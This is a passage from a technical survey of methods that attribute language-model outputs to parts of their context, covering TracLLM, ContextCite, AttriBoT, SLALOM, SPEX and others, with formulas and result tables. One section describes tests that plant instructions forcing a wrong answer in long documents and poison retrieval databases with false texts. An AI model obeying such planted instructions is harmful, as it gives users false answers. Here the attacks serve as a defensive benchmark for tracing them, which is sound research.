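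Averaging only a source's largest contributions no longer gives a Shapley value. In "not good", the contributions of "good" are +1 and −1, so averaging only the larger half gives +1 instead of 0. This rule also favours sources whose contributions vary more. If a source's contributions are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, the top fifth average about $1.4\sigma$. The method can also run the search with several scoring rules and take the highest score each source receives.

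To test the method, Wang and colleagues planted five copies of an instruction in each document. The instruction told the model to give a particular wrong answer, and they checked whether the highest-scoring passages contained it. The documents averaged between 10,600 and 18,400 words, depending on the dataset. In a second test, they planted false texts in a database from which the system retrieved 50 texts per question. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on the longest documents (NarrativeQA) and on one set of retrieved texts (NQ). Precision is the share of reported passages that were malicious.

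| Method | NarrativeQA: precision | NarrativeQA: seconds | NQ: precision | NQ: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One passage at a time | 0.95 | 5 | 0.87 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.21 | 464 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.71 | 1,043 | 0.82 | 152 |
| ContextCite | 0.78 | 648 | 0.83 | 180 |
| TracLLM | 0.96 | 645 | 0.89 | 144 |

Wang and colleagues chose the number of runs for the Shapley estimate and for ContextCite, a regression method, so that each would need about as much computation as TracLLM. The Shapley estimate used only five or ten orders. TracLLM was therefore more accurate for about the same computation or less, but the table doesn't show how much faster it is at equal accuracy.

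The first method in the table gives the model only one passage as context and computes the probability of the original response. On NarrativeQA it nearly matched TracLLM in less than a hundredth of the time. The test favors this method because any one of the five copies of the instruction can produce the wrong answer on its own. Leave-one-out fails because removing one copy leaves four others. These results provide little evidence about responses that depend on several different passages.

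### Sources that matter only together

Suppose a response depends on two sources, A and B, and a score of 1 means the model gives the response. The three scoring rules treat A very differently.

| What the response requires | A as the only source | Drop when A is removed | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Either A or B | 1 | 0 | ½ |

If the response requires two sources in different groups, a search that tests each group alone scores both groups at zero. The search can then discard them in the first round, because irrelevant text gets the same score. A search based on leave-one-out makes the same mistake when either source alone is enough.

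Shapley values avoid both mistakes. Wang and colleagues prove that their search finds every relevant source if the response requires every source in some set, or if any one source in the set is enough. In both cases, only groups that contain a member of the set have a positive Shapley value. If $K$ is at least the size of the set, there are never more than $K$ such groups, so the search keeps them all.

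The proof requires exact Shapley values and a large enough $K$. Suppose a response depends on three sources in three different groups, and $K = 2$. Each of these groups has a value of ⅓ and the others have zero, so the search has to drop one of the three. The model can't give the response from the remaining text, so every later score is zero. The search then chooses between groups at random and may lose the other two sources as well, but it still reports two passages.

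Sampling too few orders can cause a similar failure. When a response requires both A and B, whichever is added later gets all the credit in that order. With five orders, there is a 1 in 16 chance that one of the two gets no credit in a given round.

Scoring sources in groups can also miss sources whose effects cancel. If one passage raises the log-probability of a response by 2 and another in the same group lowers it by 2, the group may score zero and the search may discard both. Scoring pairs of sources directly would help detect such cases, but 200 sources form 19,900 pairs.

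### Sparse regression

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, score all the sources at once instead of searching for them. Their method is a version of LIME. In each run, it keeps each source with a probability of one half, deletes the rest, and computes the probability $p$ of the original response. It converts $p$ to log-odds, because a linear formula can produce values outside the range from 0 to 1, and then fits a surrogate model by Lasso regression:

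$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(g_i - b - \sum_j w_j v_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

Here $g_i$ is the log-odds in run $i$, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 if source $j$ was present and 0 if not. The weights $w_j$ are the attribution scores. The last term penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and ContextCite used 32 runs. Without the penalty, 32 outputs would not be enough to determine 98 weights. But two sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each one. A formula with only a few nonzero weights therefore predicted the outputs well.

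A simple calculation shows why so few runs can be enough. Suppose that only two of the 98 sources affect the output, and that their effects are equal and additive. Across the runs, the presence of each has a correlation of about 0.71 with the output. The other 96 sources correlate with the output only by chance. With 32 runs, these chance correlations have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{32} \approx 0.18$, and the largest is typically just under 0.5, so the two relevant sources stand out.

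If ten sources matter equally, each has a correlation of only 0.32 with the output, which is too low to distinguish from chance correlations. With 256 runs, the largest chance correlation falls to about 0.17, and the ten sources can be identified.

The total number of sources has much less effect on how many runs are needed. Among 10,000 sources, about 70 runs would keep the largest chance correlation just under 0.5, so two relevant sources would still stand out. Each run would take longer, though, because the model has to read half of a longer prompt.

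Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that few sources were relevant to a typical statement by Llama-3-8B, in both news summaries and question answering. They counted a source as relevant if removing it changed the probability of the response by a factor of at least two. If two sentences state the same fact, neither may meet this threshold, so the model may be able to draw on more sources than they counted.

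ContextCite was tested on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with Wikipedia articles, sets of documents and news stories as contexts. With 32 runs of the model, it matched or outperformed leave-one-out, attention weights, gradient norms and text similarity. For a context of 98 sentences, 32 runs are about a third of what leave-one-out needs. Each run also includes only half the text on average, so the model processes about a sixth as many tokens as it would with leave-one-out.

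One of the two measures favours ContextCite because it checks how well the scores predict the effect of removing random sets of sources, which is what ContextCite's regression learned to predict. The other measure, the fall in the response's log-probability after removing the one, three or five highest-scoring sources, doesn't have this problem.

This method also handles repetition poorly. If a context states a fact in $k$ places and any one is enough, the model lacks the fact only in runs where all $k$ copies are missing, which is about one run in 32 for five copies. Without the penalty and with unlimited runs, the regression would give each copy a weight of $1/2^{k-1}$ times the fact's effect, which is 1/2 for two copies, 1/16 for five and 1/512 for ten.

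This may help explain why ContextCite did worse than TracLLM on documents with five planted instructions, even with 500 runs. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' own tests on planted instructions, ContextCite ranked the instruction first more than 95% of the time.

### Faster runs

Another way to reduce computation is to make each run faster. TextGenSHAP, which Enouen and colleagues tested on T5 models, reuses answers that many coalitions share. This doesn't change the scores, but it would help less with long answers, which are rarely identical. TextGenSHAP also skips the tokens in documents that seem unimportant, so it can miss a token that matters.

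*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) speeds up leave-one-out for models with about 70 billion parameters. It keeps the model's response fixed and computes that response's probability after each removal, so the model doesn't have to generate new text. It then combines three techniques.

The first method is to reuse the stored vectors for the text before the removed source. This made leave-one-out about 1.6 times as fast, less than the expected doubling, and barely changed the results.

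They also remove whole paragraphs first, keep the highest-scoring ones, and remove single sentences only from this shorter text. Suppose a context has 20 paragraphs of ten sentences each, and the method keeps four paragraphs. The first step takes 20 runs on nearly the full text. The second takes 40 runs on a text one-fifth as long, so the total equals about 28 full-length runs instead of 200.

The largest reduction in computation comes from using a smaller proxy model of the same family. The large model produces the response, and the small one computes how the probability of that response changes when a source is removed. An analyst can use the small model's scores directly, or use them to choose a few sources for the large model to rescore. The table gives the theoretical speed-ups for 200 sources, based on the formulas in the AttriBoT paper.

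| Technique | Example | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing stored vectors | Any model | 2 |
| Paragraphs first | Ten sentences per paragraph, keep 20% | 7.4 |
| Smaller model | 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion | 8.8 |
| Smaller model | 1 billion instead of 70 billion | 70 |
| Smaller model, then the large one | 8 billion, keep 10% of sources | 8.1 |

Scoring the best sources again with the large model adds very little computation, because the model processes only a tenth of the text for a tenth of the sources.

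Liu, Kandpal and Raffel tested these techniques on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, with contexts ranging from Wikipedia text to whole research papers. Combinations of the techniques made leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast, and still identified the sources it ranks as most important better than earlier methods did. One of those methods, ContextCite, estimates the effects of removing many sources at once, so its disagreement with leave-one-out isn't necessarily an error.

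On HotpotQA, where the model answers questions using several Wikipedia articles, the sentence scores of Llama 3.1 70B had a correlation of 0.94 with those of an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 with those of a 1-billion-parameter model. These correlations may overstate the agreement on individual sources, because when most scores are close to zero, the few large ones mostly determine the correlation.

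The share of important sources that the small model finds is more informative. The ten sources that the 8-billion-parameter model scored highest included 85% of those that stood out for the 70-billion-parameter model. Scoring only these ten with the large model therefore leaves out the other 15%.

The paragraph step has a similar basis, since the correlation between a paragraph's score and the sum of its sentences' scores was 0.97 for Llama 3.1 70B. But none of these techniques corrects the errors of leave-one-out itself, which found few of the planted instructions when each document contained five copies.

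### Estimates without removing anything

Asking the model which sources it used takes very little computation, but the citations can be imprecise. On the NarrativeQA documents with planted instructions, Llama-3.1-8B took 3.4 seconds to cite its sources, with a precision of only 0.25, compared with 0.74 on the retrieved NQ texts. Wang and colleagues point out that planted instructions can also mislead a model about what to cite.

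Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to rank the parts of news articles by their importance to its summaries. On CNN/Daily Mail, the ranking scored 13.5 on their faithfulness measure, compared with 14.1 for C-LIME. On XSUM, it scored 10.5, compared with 12.7 for C-LIME. For Granite-3.3-8B, a much smaller model, C-LIME with access to the response's log-probability scored about twice as high as the model's own ranking on both datasets.

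Attention weights can also be used for attribution with little extra computation, because the model already calculates them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues averaged them over all layers and all heads, the separate attention calculations within a layer. This average performed almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

AT2, a method from 2025, learns how much weight to give each head instead of averaging them equally. Its score for source $i$ has the form

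$$\text{score}_i = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_{ih}$$

where $a_{ih}$ is the attention from the response to source $i$ in head $h$. On a set of training prompts, the method removes sources, records how the response's probability changes, and chooses the coefficients $\theta_h$ so that the scores predict these changes. A new prompt then needs no removals. The saving depends on the coefficients working for prompts unlike the training ones, and on attention containing enough information to predict what a removal would do.

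TokenShapley uses a nearest-neighbour model in place of the language model. This model stores tokens from the context, each paired with a vector that represents the text before it. To predict a token of the response, it finds stored vectors similar to the current one and uses the tokens paired with them.

Exact Shapley values are easy to compute for such a model, because a coalition's value depends only on the nearest examples that it contains. In the simplest case, the prediction comes from the single nearest example. Number the examples from nearest (1) to farthest ($N$), and let $m_i$ be 1 if example $i$ has the right token and 0 if not. The Shapley values are then

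$$\phi_N = \frac{m_N}{N}, \qquad \phi_i = \phi_{i+1} + \frac{m_i - m_{i+1}}{i}$$

If there are three examples and only the middle one has the wrong token, the farthest gets 1/3, the middle one gets 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and the nearest gets −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. These sum to 1, the value of the full collection. The calculation takes one sort and one pass through the list, instead of a run for each of the $2^N$ coalitions.

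### Does the result still explain the original model?

Reusing stored vectors and decoding faster leave the scores essentially unchanged. ContextCite and TracLLM also measure the original model's behaviour, because they use that model in every run. But TracLLM computes its later scores on a shortened prompt. A source may contribute more there than in the full text because other sources that supply the same fact have been removed.

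Scores from a smaller model measure how much each passage affects that model's output, which can differ from the passage's effect on the model that generated the answer. Suppose a context includes a historical date that a 70-billion-parameter model also learned in training. Removing the passage hardly affects that model's answer. A 1-billion-parameter model may be unable to produce the date on its own, so the probability it assigns to the answer drops sharply without the passage. The passage therefore gets a high score, even though the larger model could produce the answer without it. The score can also be too low when an answer requires reasoning that the smaller model can't do.

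TokenShapley's scores can also be wrong for the original model. For example, an answer that combines two statements may have no close match in the context, even though the language model used both. AT2 is closer to the original model because it learns from the effects of actually removing parts of the context, but its scores for a new prompt are untested predictions.

An analyst can test any of these results with two runs of the original model, one without the selected sources and one with only those sources. If the response remains probable without the selected sources, other sources may repeat the same information, or the model may not need the context. If the response becomes improbable with only the selected sources, the method has probably missed a source the model needs, as would happen in the example with three necessary sources and $K = 2$. These runs test the selection as a whole,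 not the accuracy of each source's score.

The number of runs in the table doesn't include any training done in advance.

| Method | Unit scored | Runs of the model | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| MExGen with C-LIME | Sentences, then phrases or words in a few of them | 5 to 10 per unit in each pass | Important words are in sentences that score highly as a whole |
| TracLLM with Shapley values | Groups of passages, then single passages | 64 per order for 200 passages and $K = 5$ | No group that matters drops out early |
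| ContextCite | Usually sentences | 32 to 256 in the original tests | Few sources matter, and their effects add up |
| TextGenSHAP | Documents, then tokens in some of them | One more than the number of parts, per order | Unimportant documents contain no important tokens |
| AttriBoT | Sentences or paragraphs | One per group, then one per remaining source | The smaller model relies on the same sources, and sources don't repeat each other |
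| AT2 | Sources in the context | No removals for a new prompt | Attention predicts the effects of removal |
| TokenShapley | Tokens | No removals | The nearest-neighbour model uses the context as the language model does |

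## Can one score per token describe a transformer?

LIME, KernelSHAP and ContextCite all fit additive formulas, which predict the output as a constant plus a fixed weight for each part of the text that is present. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, do not naturally compute such sums, because their attention layers take weighted averages.

### Averages instead of sums

Suppose a simple model gives "good" a value of 1 and "film" a value of 0, and its only attention layer averages the values of the words in the text.

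| Text | Output |
|---|---|
| good | 1 |
| film | 0 |
| good good | 1 |
| good film | 0.5 |

Suppose an additive formula has a constant $b$ and weights $g$ for "good" and $f$ for "film". Fitting "good" and "good good" requires $b + g = 1$ and $b + 2g = 1$, so $g = 0$ and $b = 1$. Fitting "film" requires $b + f = 0$, so $f = -1$. The formula then predicts $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$ for "good film", but the model outputs 0.5, so no additive formula fits all four texts, even with a constant.

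The formula could fit these four texts if a word's weight depended on its position, with 0 for "good" and −0.5 for "film" in second place. It would then predict 0 for "film good", but the model again outputs 0.5.

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, found the same pattern in a four-layer BERT model. The model's log-odds score was 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect", and −2.6 for "worst". To fit these scores, an additive formula must give "perfect" a weight of zero when it is the second word. The formula therefore predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect", but BERT's score was 0.0.

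### The additivity theorem

Leemann and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer can't equal an additive function on all texts up to a given length, unless the function is constant or depends only on the first token. The theorem covers BERT-type and decoder-only models with any number of layers.

The proof uses texts that repeat a single token $k$ times. Softmax makes the attention weights sum to one, and identical tokens get equal weights of $1/k$. Every copy also has the same value vector $u$, so the attention output is

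$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{k}\, u = u$$

however many copies there are. Every position leaves the layer with the same vector, so the argument also applies to the next layer, and the final output can't depend on $k$. An additive function changes by the token's weight with each new copy, so all weights after the first position must be zero.

The simplified transformer has no positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position. The proof also requires texts made up only of copies of one token. BERT and many decoder-only models break this condition by putting a special token at the start of every text. If the start token gets as much attention as any other token, one copy of a repeated token receives 1/2 of the attention and two copies together receive 2/3, so the model's output can depend on the number of copies.

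Such a model could even compute a sum. With $n$ words after the start token, averaging can produce both the sum of the word weights divided by $n+1$ and the number $1/(n+1)$. Dividing the first by the second gives the sum. A large enough feed-forward network, the part of each layer that follows attention, can closely approximate this division for texts of limited length.

The theorem doesn't show that a deep model in actual use is far from additive. Leemann and colleagues argue that positional embeddings make little difference in practice, because the network would have to undo the softmax for an enormous number of possible texts. But undoing it by division wouldn't require treating each text separately, so the number of texts doesn't rule this out.

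To test whether trained models learn sums, Leemann and colleagues trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on artificial texts made from ten words, where the true log-odds of the label were the sum of fixed word weights. They then tested the models on texts that repeated only the word "perfect". The transformers' outputs stayed almost constant as the texts got longer, whereas a small fully connected network came close to the correct sums.

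Texts like these almost never occurred in training, where "perfect" made up about 5% of the words. On new, ordinary texts, a linear formula predicted the outputs of a 12-layer GPT-2 with a mean squared error of 0.26. The true log-odds of these ordinary texts have a variance of about 5.6, so if GPT-2's outputs varied by a similar amount, the formula captured most of the variation.

Attribution also needs a formula only for reduced versions of one text, and the method of removal affects whether an additive formula fits. If a placeholder with a value of 0 replaces each missing word and gets the same attention, the averaging model always divides by the same length, so its output is exactly additive. Deleting words breaks additivity because it changes the length.

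Even with deletion, an additive formula works well when few words are missing. Suppose a text has 100 words, half with a value of 1 and half with 0. Deleting one word with a value of 1 lowers the average by 0.005. Deleting ten such words lowers it by 0.056, close to the 0.051 predicted by adding the single effects. Deleting 40 lowers it by 0.33, but the additive prediction is only 0.20.

### A value and an importance for each token

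Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate that averages as attention does. SLALOM, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, gives each token a value $v$ and an importance $s$, and predicts the log-odds

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s(t_i))}{\sum_j \exp(s(t_j))}$$

A token's value is the output for that token alone, and its importance sets its weight relative to the other tokens. SLALOM fits all four texts in the "good film" example when the tokens have equal importance.

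In principle, fitting SLALOM to a text with $V$ different tokens takes only $2V - 1$ runs of the model. Running each token alone gives its value, and running tokens in pairs gives their importances. For example, if "good film" scored 0.75 instead of 0.5, "good" would have three times the weight of "film", so their importances would differ by $\log 3$. Leemann and colleagues found this procedure numerically unstable, so they fit SLALOM either to random pairs of tokens from the text, which makes each run very fast, or to versions of the text with up to five tokens deleted.

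The version fitted to deletions best predicted how outputs changed when up to ten random tokens were removed. Its mean squared error was up to 70% lower than the next-best method's. However, it was fitted to deletions similar to those in the test, while LIME and KernelSHAP are normally fitted to texts with many more words missing. A linear formula fitted to the same deletions as this version would be a fairer comparison.

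SLALOM had no such advantage at finding the most influential tokens. Leemann and colleagues combine its two scores into one to rank tokens. The table shows the average drop in predictions across BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 as the researchers deleted the top-ranked tokens from film reviews (IMDB) and restaurant reviews (Yelp). Larger drops are better. The times are for one text, with 5,000 samples for methods that sample.

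| Method | IMDB | Yelp | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLALOM, fitted to deletions | 0.866 | 0.687 | 3.8 |
| SLALOM, fitted to pairs | 0.852 | 0.801 | 2.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.868 | 0.854 | 11.6 |
| LIME | 0.731 | 0.663 | 3.9 |
| AttnLRP | 0.850 | 0.788 | 0.02 |

KernelSHAP gives each token a single score, and it had the best average on both datasets. Part of the reason may be that SLALOM's combined score, $v\exp(s)$, leaves out a term. Leemann and colleagues derive the score from the slope of the output $F$ as a token fades out, $\alpha_i(v_i - F)$, but drop the $-F$. Suppose two words have values of 1 and 3 and equal importances, so the output is 2. The word with value 1 gets a positive combined score, although deleting it would raise the output to 3.

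The separate scores can still be useful. Leemann and colleagues used them to find that words such as "somehow" and "anyway" had strongly negative values in a BERT model trained on film reviews. They then made four small edits to a positive review, some of which added such words, and the model classified it as negative.

Most of these models had two or six layers. Leemann and colleagues also applied SLALOM to larger models, but tested it less on them. For BLOOM-7.1B, a decoder-only model, they compared SLALOM's scores with words that people had marked as important. For GPT-4-turbo, they only showed which words SLALOM highlighted.

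SLALOM also can't represent negation, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest values in the text. If "never" and "fails" each score −1 alone, SLALOM must give "never fails" a score of −1, although the phrase is usually praise.

### Interactions between tokens

An interaction is the part of a joint effect that the separate effects don't account for. For two parts A and B and a value function $v$, it is

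$$I(A,B) = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$$

Suppose a classifier scores the empty text 0, "never" and "fails" −1 each, and "never fails" +1. The interaction is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3. A negative interaction can mean that two parts repeat the same information. For larger sets, the definition subtracts the effects of all smaller subsets in the same way:

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |T|}\, v(T)$$

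*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to show what a single score per word leaves out. Additive methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although neither word is positive by itself. In the toy classifier, each word has a Shapley value of +0.5.

Measuring every interaction is impossible for a long text. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs of words, about 166 million triples and more than 8 trillion sets of five. According to Kang and colleagues, methods that list every interaction up to a given size work only for inputs with about 20 parts or fewer.

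### SPEX

SPEX relies on the assumption that only a few interactions matter. It represents the value function by its Fourier transform:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

Each coefficient $F(T)$ is added if the coalition $S$ contains an even number of the parts in $T$, and subtracted if the number is odd. In the "never fails" example, the coefficient is 0.75 for the pair and −0.25 for the empty set and for each single word. The pair's coefficient is the largest, but the others are needed to reproduce the four scores exactly.

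A full transform needs the model's output for every coalition. SPEX instead runs the model on a small, structured set of coalitions, chosen so that a transform of their outputs gives sums of coefficients. The main setting uses three sets of 256 sums, each grouping the coefficients differently. If few coefficients are large, many sums contain just one large coefficient, but SPEX still has to identify which set of words that coefficient belongs to.

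To do this, SPEX repeats the runs with some words switched from present to absent or from absent to present. A coefficient changes sign if an odd number of the words in its set are switched. If eight words are numbered from 0 to 7 in binary, switching all the words with a 1 in the first digit, then the second, then the third, produces a pattern of sign changes that identifies any single word. To identify sets of up to five words, SPEX chooses the switches with an error-correcting code, which tolerates some noise from smaller coefficients. It then subtracts each coefficient it finds from the other sums that contain it, which can reveal more coefficients.

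The number of switches grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. SPEX makes 21,504 runs for 30 parts and 43,008 for 1,000. For texts of up to 14 parts, SPEX makes more runs than there are coalitions, so an analyst could run every coalition instead.

Kang and colleagues measured how well each method predicted outputs for random coalitions. Their measure, $R^2$, is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average output, and negative for anything worse. Each method learned from the same number of runs. In the table, the parts are words for film reviews and DROP (questions about a paragraph), and sentences for HotpotQA.

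| Task | Model | Parts | SPEX | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | 512–1,013 | 0.73 | 0.61 | −4.78 |
| DROP | Llama-3.2-3B | 128–255 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| DROP | Llama-3.2-3B | 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.43 | −5.29 |
| DROP | Llama-3.2-3B | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

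SPEX always predicted better than LIME, but on the longer texts its lead was between 0.05 and 0.12. It left about half of the variation unexplained on DROP texts of more than 256 words. Interactions clearly affected these models' outputs, but SPEX captured only some of them.

One example suggests how interactions can help with debugging. Kang and colleagues altered the trolley problem so that the trolley moves away from the people on the track. When asked whether it is true that you should not pull the lever, GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. KernelSHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction that involved both occurrences together with "pulling" and "lever", which fits the idea that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

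Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if many interactions matter. Repeated information causes this problem. If any one of $k$ passages is enough for an answer, the transform has $2^k - 1$ coefficients of equal size, one for each nonempty set of passages. That is 31 for five passages and 1,023 for ten.

### ProxySPEX

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of runs by also assuming that when a set of input parts has a large interaction, smaller subsets of it usually have large effects too. They checked this on 20 examples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, using DistilBERT and CLIP, a model that links images and text. When they left one part out of a set with one of the largest coefficients, the smaller set was also among the largest coefficients more than 80% of the time on average. The check did not include a decoder-only model.

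ProxySPEX runs the model on random coalitions and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs, a series of decision trees each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A tree can split the coalitions by whether "never" is present, then split each group by whether "fails" is present. If "fails" has a different effect in the two groups, the tree represents an interaction between the two words. The method then calculates the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve nearly all the accuracy in two of the tasks.

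Trees are built one split at a time, so they can miss an interaction if none of its parts has an effect alone. Suppose the output is 1 if exactly one of two words is present and 0 otherwise. Splitting on either word leaves two groups with the same average output, so neither split improves the tree's predictions. Butler and colleagues found that the trees did poorly in simulations where only sets of five parts mattered, and none of their subsets did.

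On the sentiment and image-captioning tasks, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth as many runs. Butler and colleagues also compared it with Lasso, the additive regression that ContextCite uses, on four tasks including DROP and HotpotQA with Llama models (the main text and the appendix give different versions). ProxySPEX's $R^2$ was about 15% to 25% higher on average, and it kept improving with more runs after Lasso had levelled off.

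These comparisons used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ runs for $n$ parts, or about 9,000 to 36,000 for 500 words. ContextCite's original tests used 32 to 256 runs, but with sentences rather than words as the parts. So although *ProxySPEX* reduces the number of runs needed to find interactions, it still needs too many for routine use on long prompts.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) speeds up the step after the language model runs by calculating interactions directly from the trees. This avoids the Fourier step, which can take time proportional to $4^d$ for trees of depth $d$. The method doesn't reduce the number of language model runs.

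### What a Shapley value claims

*TT-FSI* (2026) describes Shapley values as "fundamentally limited" to additive explanations, which can't capture interactions. Leemann and colleagues likewise read a token's score as a prediction of how much the output would fall without it. On that reading, the +0.5 for "never" is far too small, since removing "never" from "never fails" lowers the score by 2.

But the definition of a Shapley value makes no such prediction. It averages a part's effect over all orders of arrival, whether or not the function is additive. It can also be written in terms of interactions:

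$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{I(S)}{|S|}$$

where the sum covers every set that contains part $i$, and the interaction of a single part is its effect alone. Each interaction is shared equally among its members, so "never" gets −1 + 3/2 = 0.5. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) makes a related point about decision trees, where one feature's Shapley value can depend on the value of another. Shapley values include interactions but don't show them separately.

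KernelSHAP's negative results in the *SPEX* experiments are weak evidence against Shapley values because, as Kang and colleagues themselves note, the values are meant to sum to the output for the full text, not to predict the outputs for reduced texts. For example, if any one of five passages is enough for an output of 1, each has a Shapley value of 1/5, which is a reasonable way to divide the credit. But these scores have an $R^2$ of −7.9 when used to predict the outputs for random subsets of the passages, because they predict too low an output for most subsets. When two passages remain, they predict 0.4, but the output is 1. Even the best additive formula has an $R^2$ of only 0.16.

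The same distinction applies to the artificial texts that repeat "perfect". The word's true weight was 1.5, but KernelSHAP gave each copy more than that in short texts and less in long ones. The models' outputs hardly grew with the number of copies, so each copy's share had to shrink. The scores described the models correctly, but the models had not learned the rule. Leemann and colleagues instead treat the mismatch as a failure to recover the true weights.

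This defence is weaker for LIME and ContextCite. Their scores are the coefficients of a formula fitted to the model's outputs, so they mean little if the formula fits badly. KernelSHAP also fits an additive formula, but only to calculate Shapley values, which remain correct even when the formula fits badly.

The defence also has a drawback for the reader, because very different functions can have the same Shapley values. If "never" and "fails" each add 0.5 in every context, they get the same scores as in the classifier where they are negative alone and positive together. Listing interactions would tell these classifiers apart, but Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are harder to read than single scores, and a list of 200 coefficients is not a simple explanation.

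An analyst can check whether additive scores also predict the model's output by holding out some of the perturbed runs and reporting the $R^2$ on them. If the $R^2$ is low, the scores may still divide the output sensibly, but a reader shouldn't use them to predict the effect of removing several words.

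## What changes when the output is a long generated text?

A chat model's answer can be hundreds of tokens long, and the analyst has to turn it into a single number before applying an attribution method. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call a rule for doing this a scalariser.

### Fixed answers and new answers

If the model's probabilities are available, the analyst can keep the original answer $y$ fixed and measure how its probability changes when part of the prompt is missing. Monteiro Paes and colleagues average the log-probability over the answer's $\ell$ tokens:

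$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the altered prompt. Dividing by $\ell$ doesn't affect the ranking of prompt parts for one answer, but it makes scores hard to compare across answers. Suppose an answer names a person several times, and removing a passage from the prompt lowers the probability of the first mention from 0.9 to 0.01. The later mentions stay probable because the fixed answer already contains the name. The total log-probability falls by 4.5 either way, but the average falls by 0.45 for a 10-token answer and by 0.045 for a 100-token answer.

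Many commercial models return only text, so the analyst has to generate a new answer from each altered prompt and compare it with the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested several scalarisers, which turn this comparison into a number. One takes the cosine similarity between embeddings of the two answers. BERTScore compares the answers token by token, and BARTScore is the probability that a second model would produce the original answer from the new one. Another uses a model that judges whether one answer follows from the other.

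The two approaches can rank the same parts of a prompt differently. Suppose a prompt contains a drug's dose and the instruction "Answer in one sentence", and the model replies "Take one tablet a day." Without the dose, it replies "Take two tablets a day." Without the instruction, it gives the right dose in a long paragraph. The scores might look like this:

| Text removed | Fall in average log-probability | Fall in similarity |
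|---|---|---|
| The dose | 1.2 | 0.05 |
| The instruction | 0.6 | 0.30 |

Comparing texts also misses changes in probability that don't alter the model's choice of words. Suppose the model always gives the more probable of two answers. If removing part of the input lowers the original answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the text stays the same and that part scores zero, although the log-probability fell by 0.41. A removal that lowers the probability from 0.51 to 0.49 reduces the log-probability by only 0.04 but changes the whole answer.

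Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared scalarisers on DistilBART, which summarised news articles, and Flan-T5-Large, which answered questions. Both models are much smaller than current chat models and have a separate encoder. Log-probability produced clearly different rankings from the text-only scalarisers. The rankings from two text-only scalarisers, BERTScore and a variant of BARTScore, also differed, with a rank correlation of only 0.75 on the summaries and 0.83 on the questions.

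They also removed the highest-scoring parts of articles and measured the effect on DistilBART's summaries with three scalarisers. Attributions based on log-probability did well on all three, so they recommend using log-probability when it is available. BERTScore came closest to it among the text-only options. But when they showed explanations to 88 machine-learning practitioners, significantly more judged the BERTScore version more faithful. The participants couldn't observe which words the model had used, so their answers show which explanation they found more convincing.

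### Random answers and Shapley values

Chat models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Naudot and colleagues examined what this does to Shapley values. For two parts A and B, the formula gives

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12[v(A) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac12[v(AB) - v(B)]$$

$$\phi_B = \tfrac12[v(B) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac12[v(AB) - v(A)]$$

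Adding the two scores cancels $v(A)$ and $v(B)$, which leaves $v(AB) - v(\varnothing)$. But if the program generates a new answer each time it needs $v(A)$, it may get 0.8 the first time and 0.7 the second. The $v(A)$ terms then leave a remainder of 0.05, so completeness fails.

Naudot and colleagues checked completeness and two other properties for four ways of computing scores.

| Method | Scores sum to the total | Parts with equal effects score equally | Parts with no effect score zero |
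|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, new answer every time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley, stored answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

The "yes" entries in the first row apply only if the values that the program happens to observe are equal. Even when a word has no influence on the model's answers, the observed values will usually differ by chance, and the word will then get a nonzero score.

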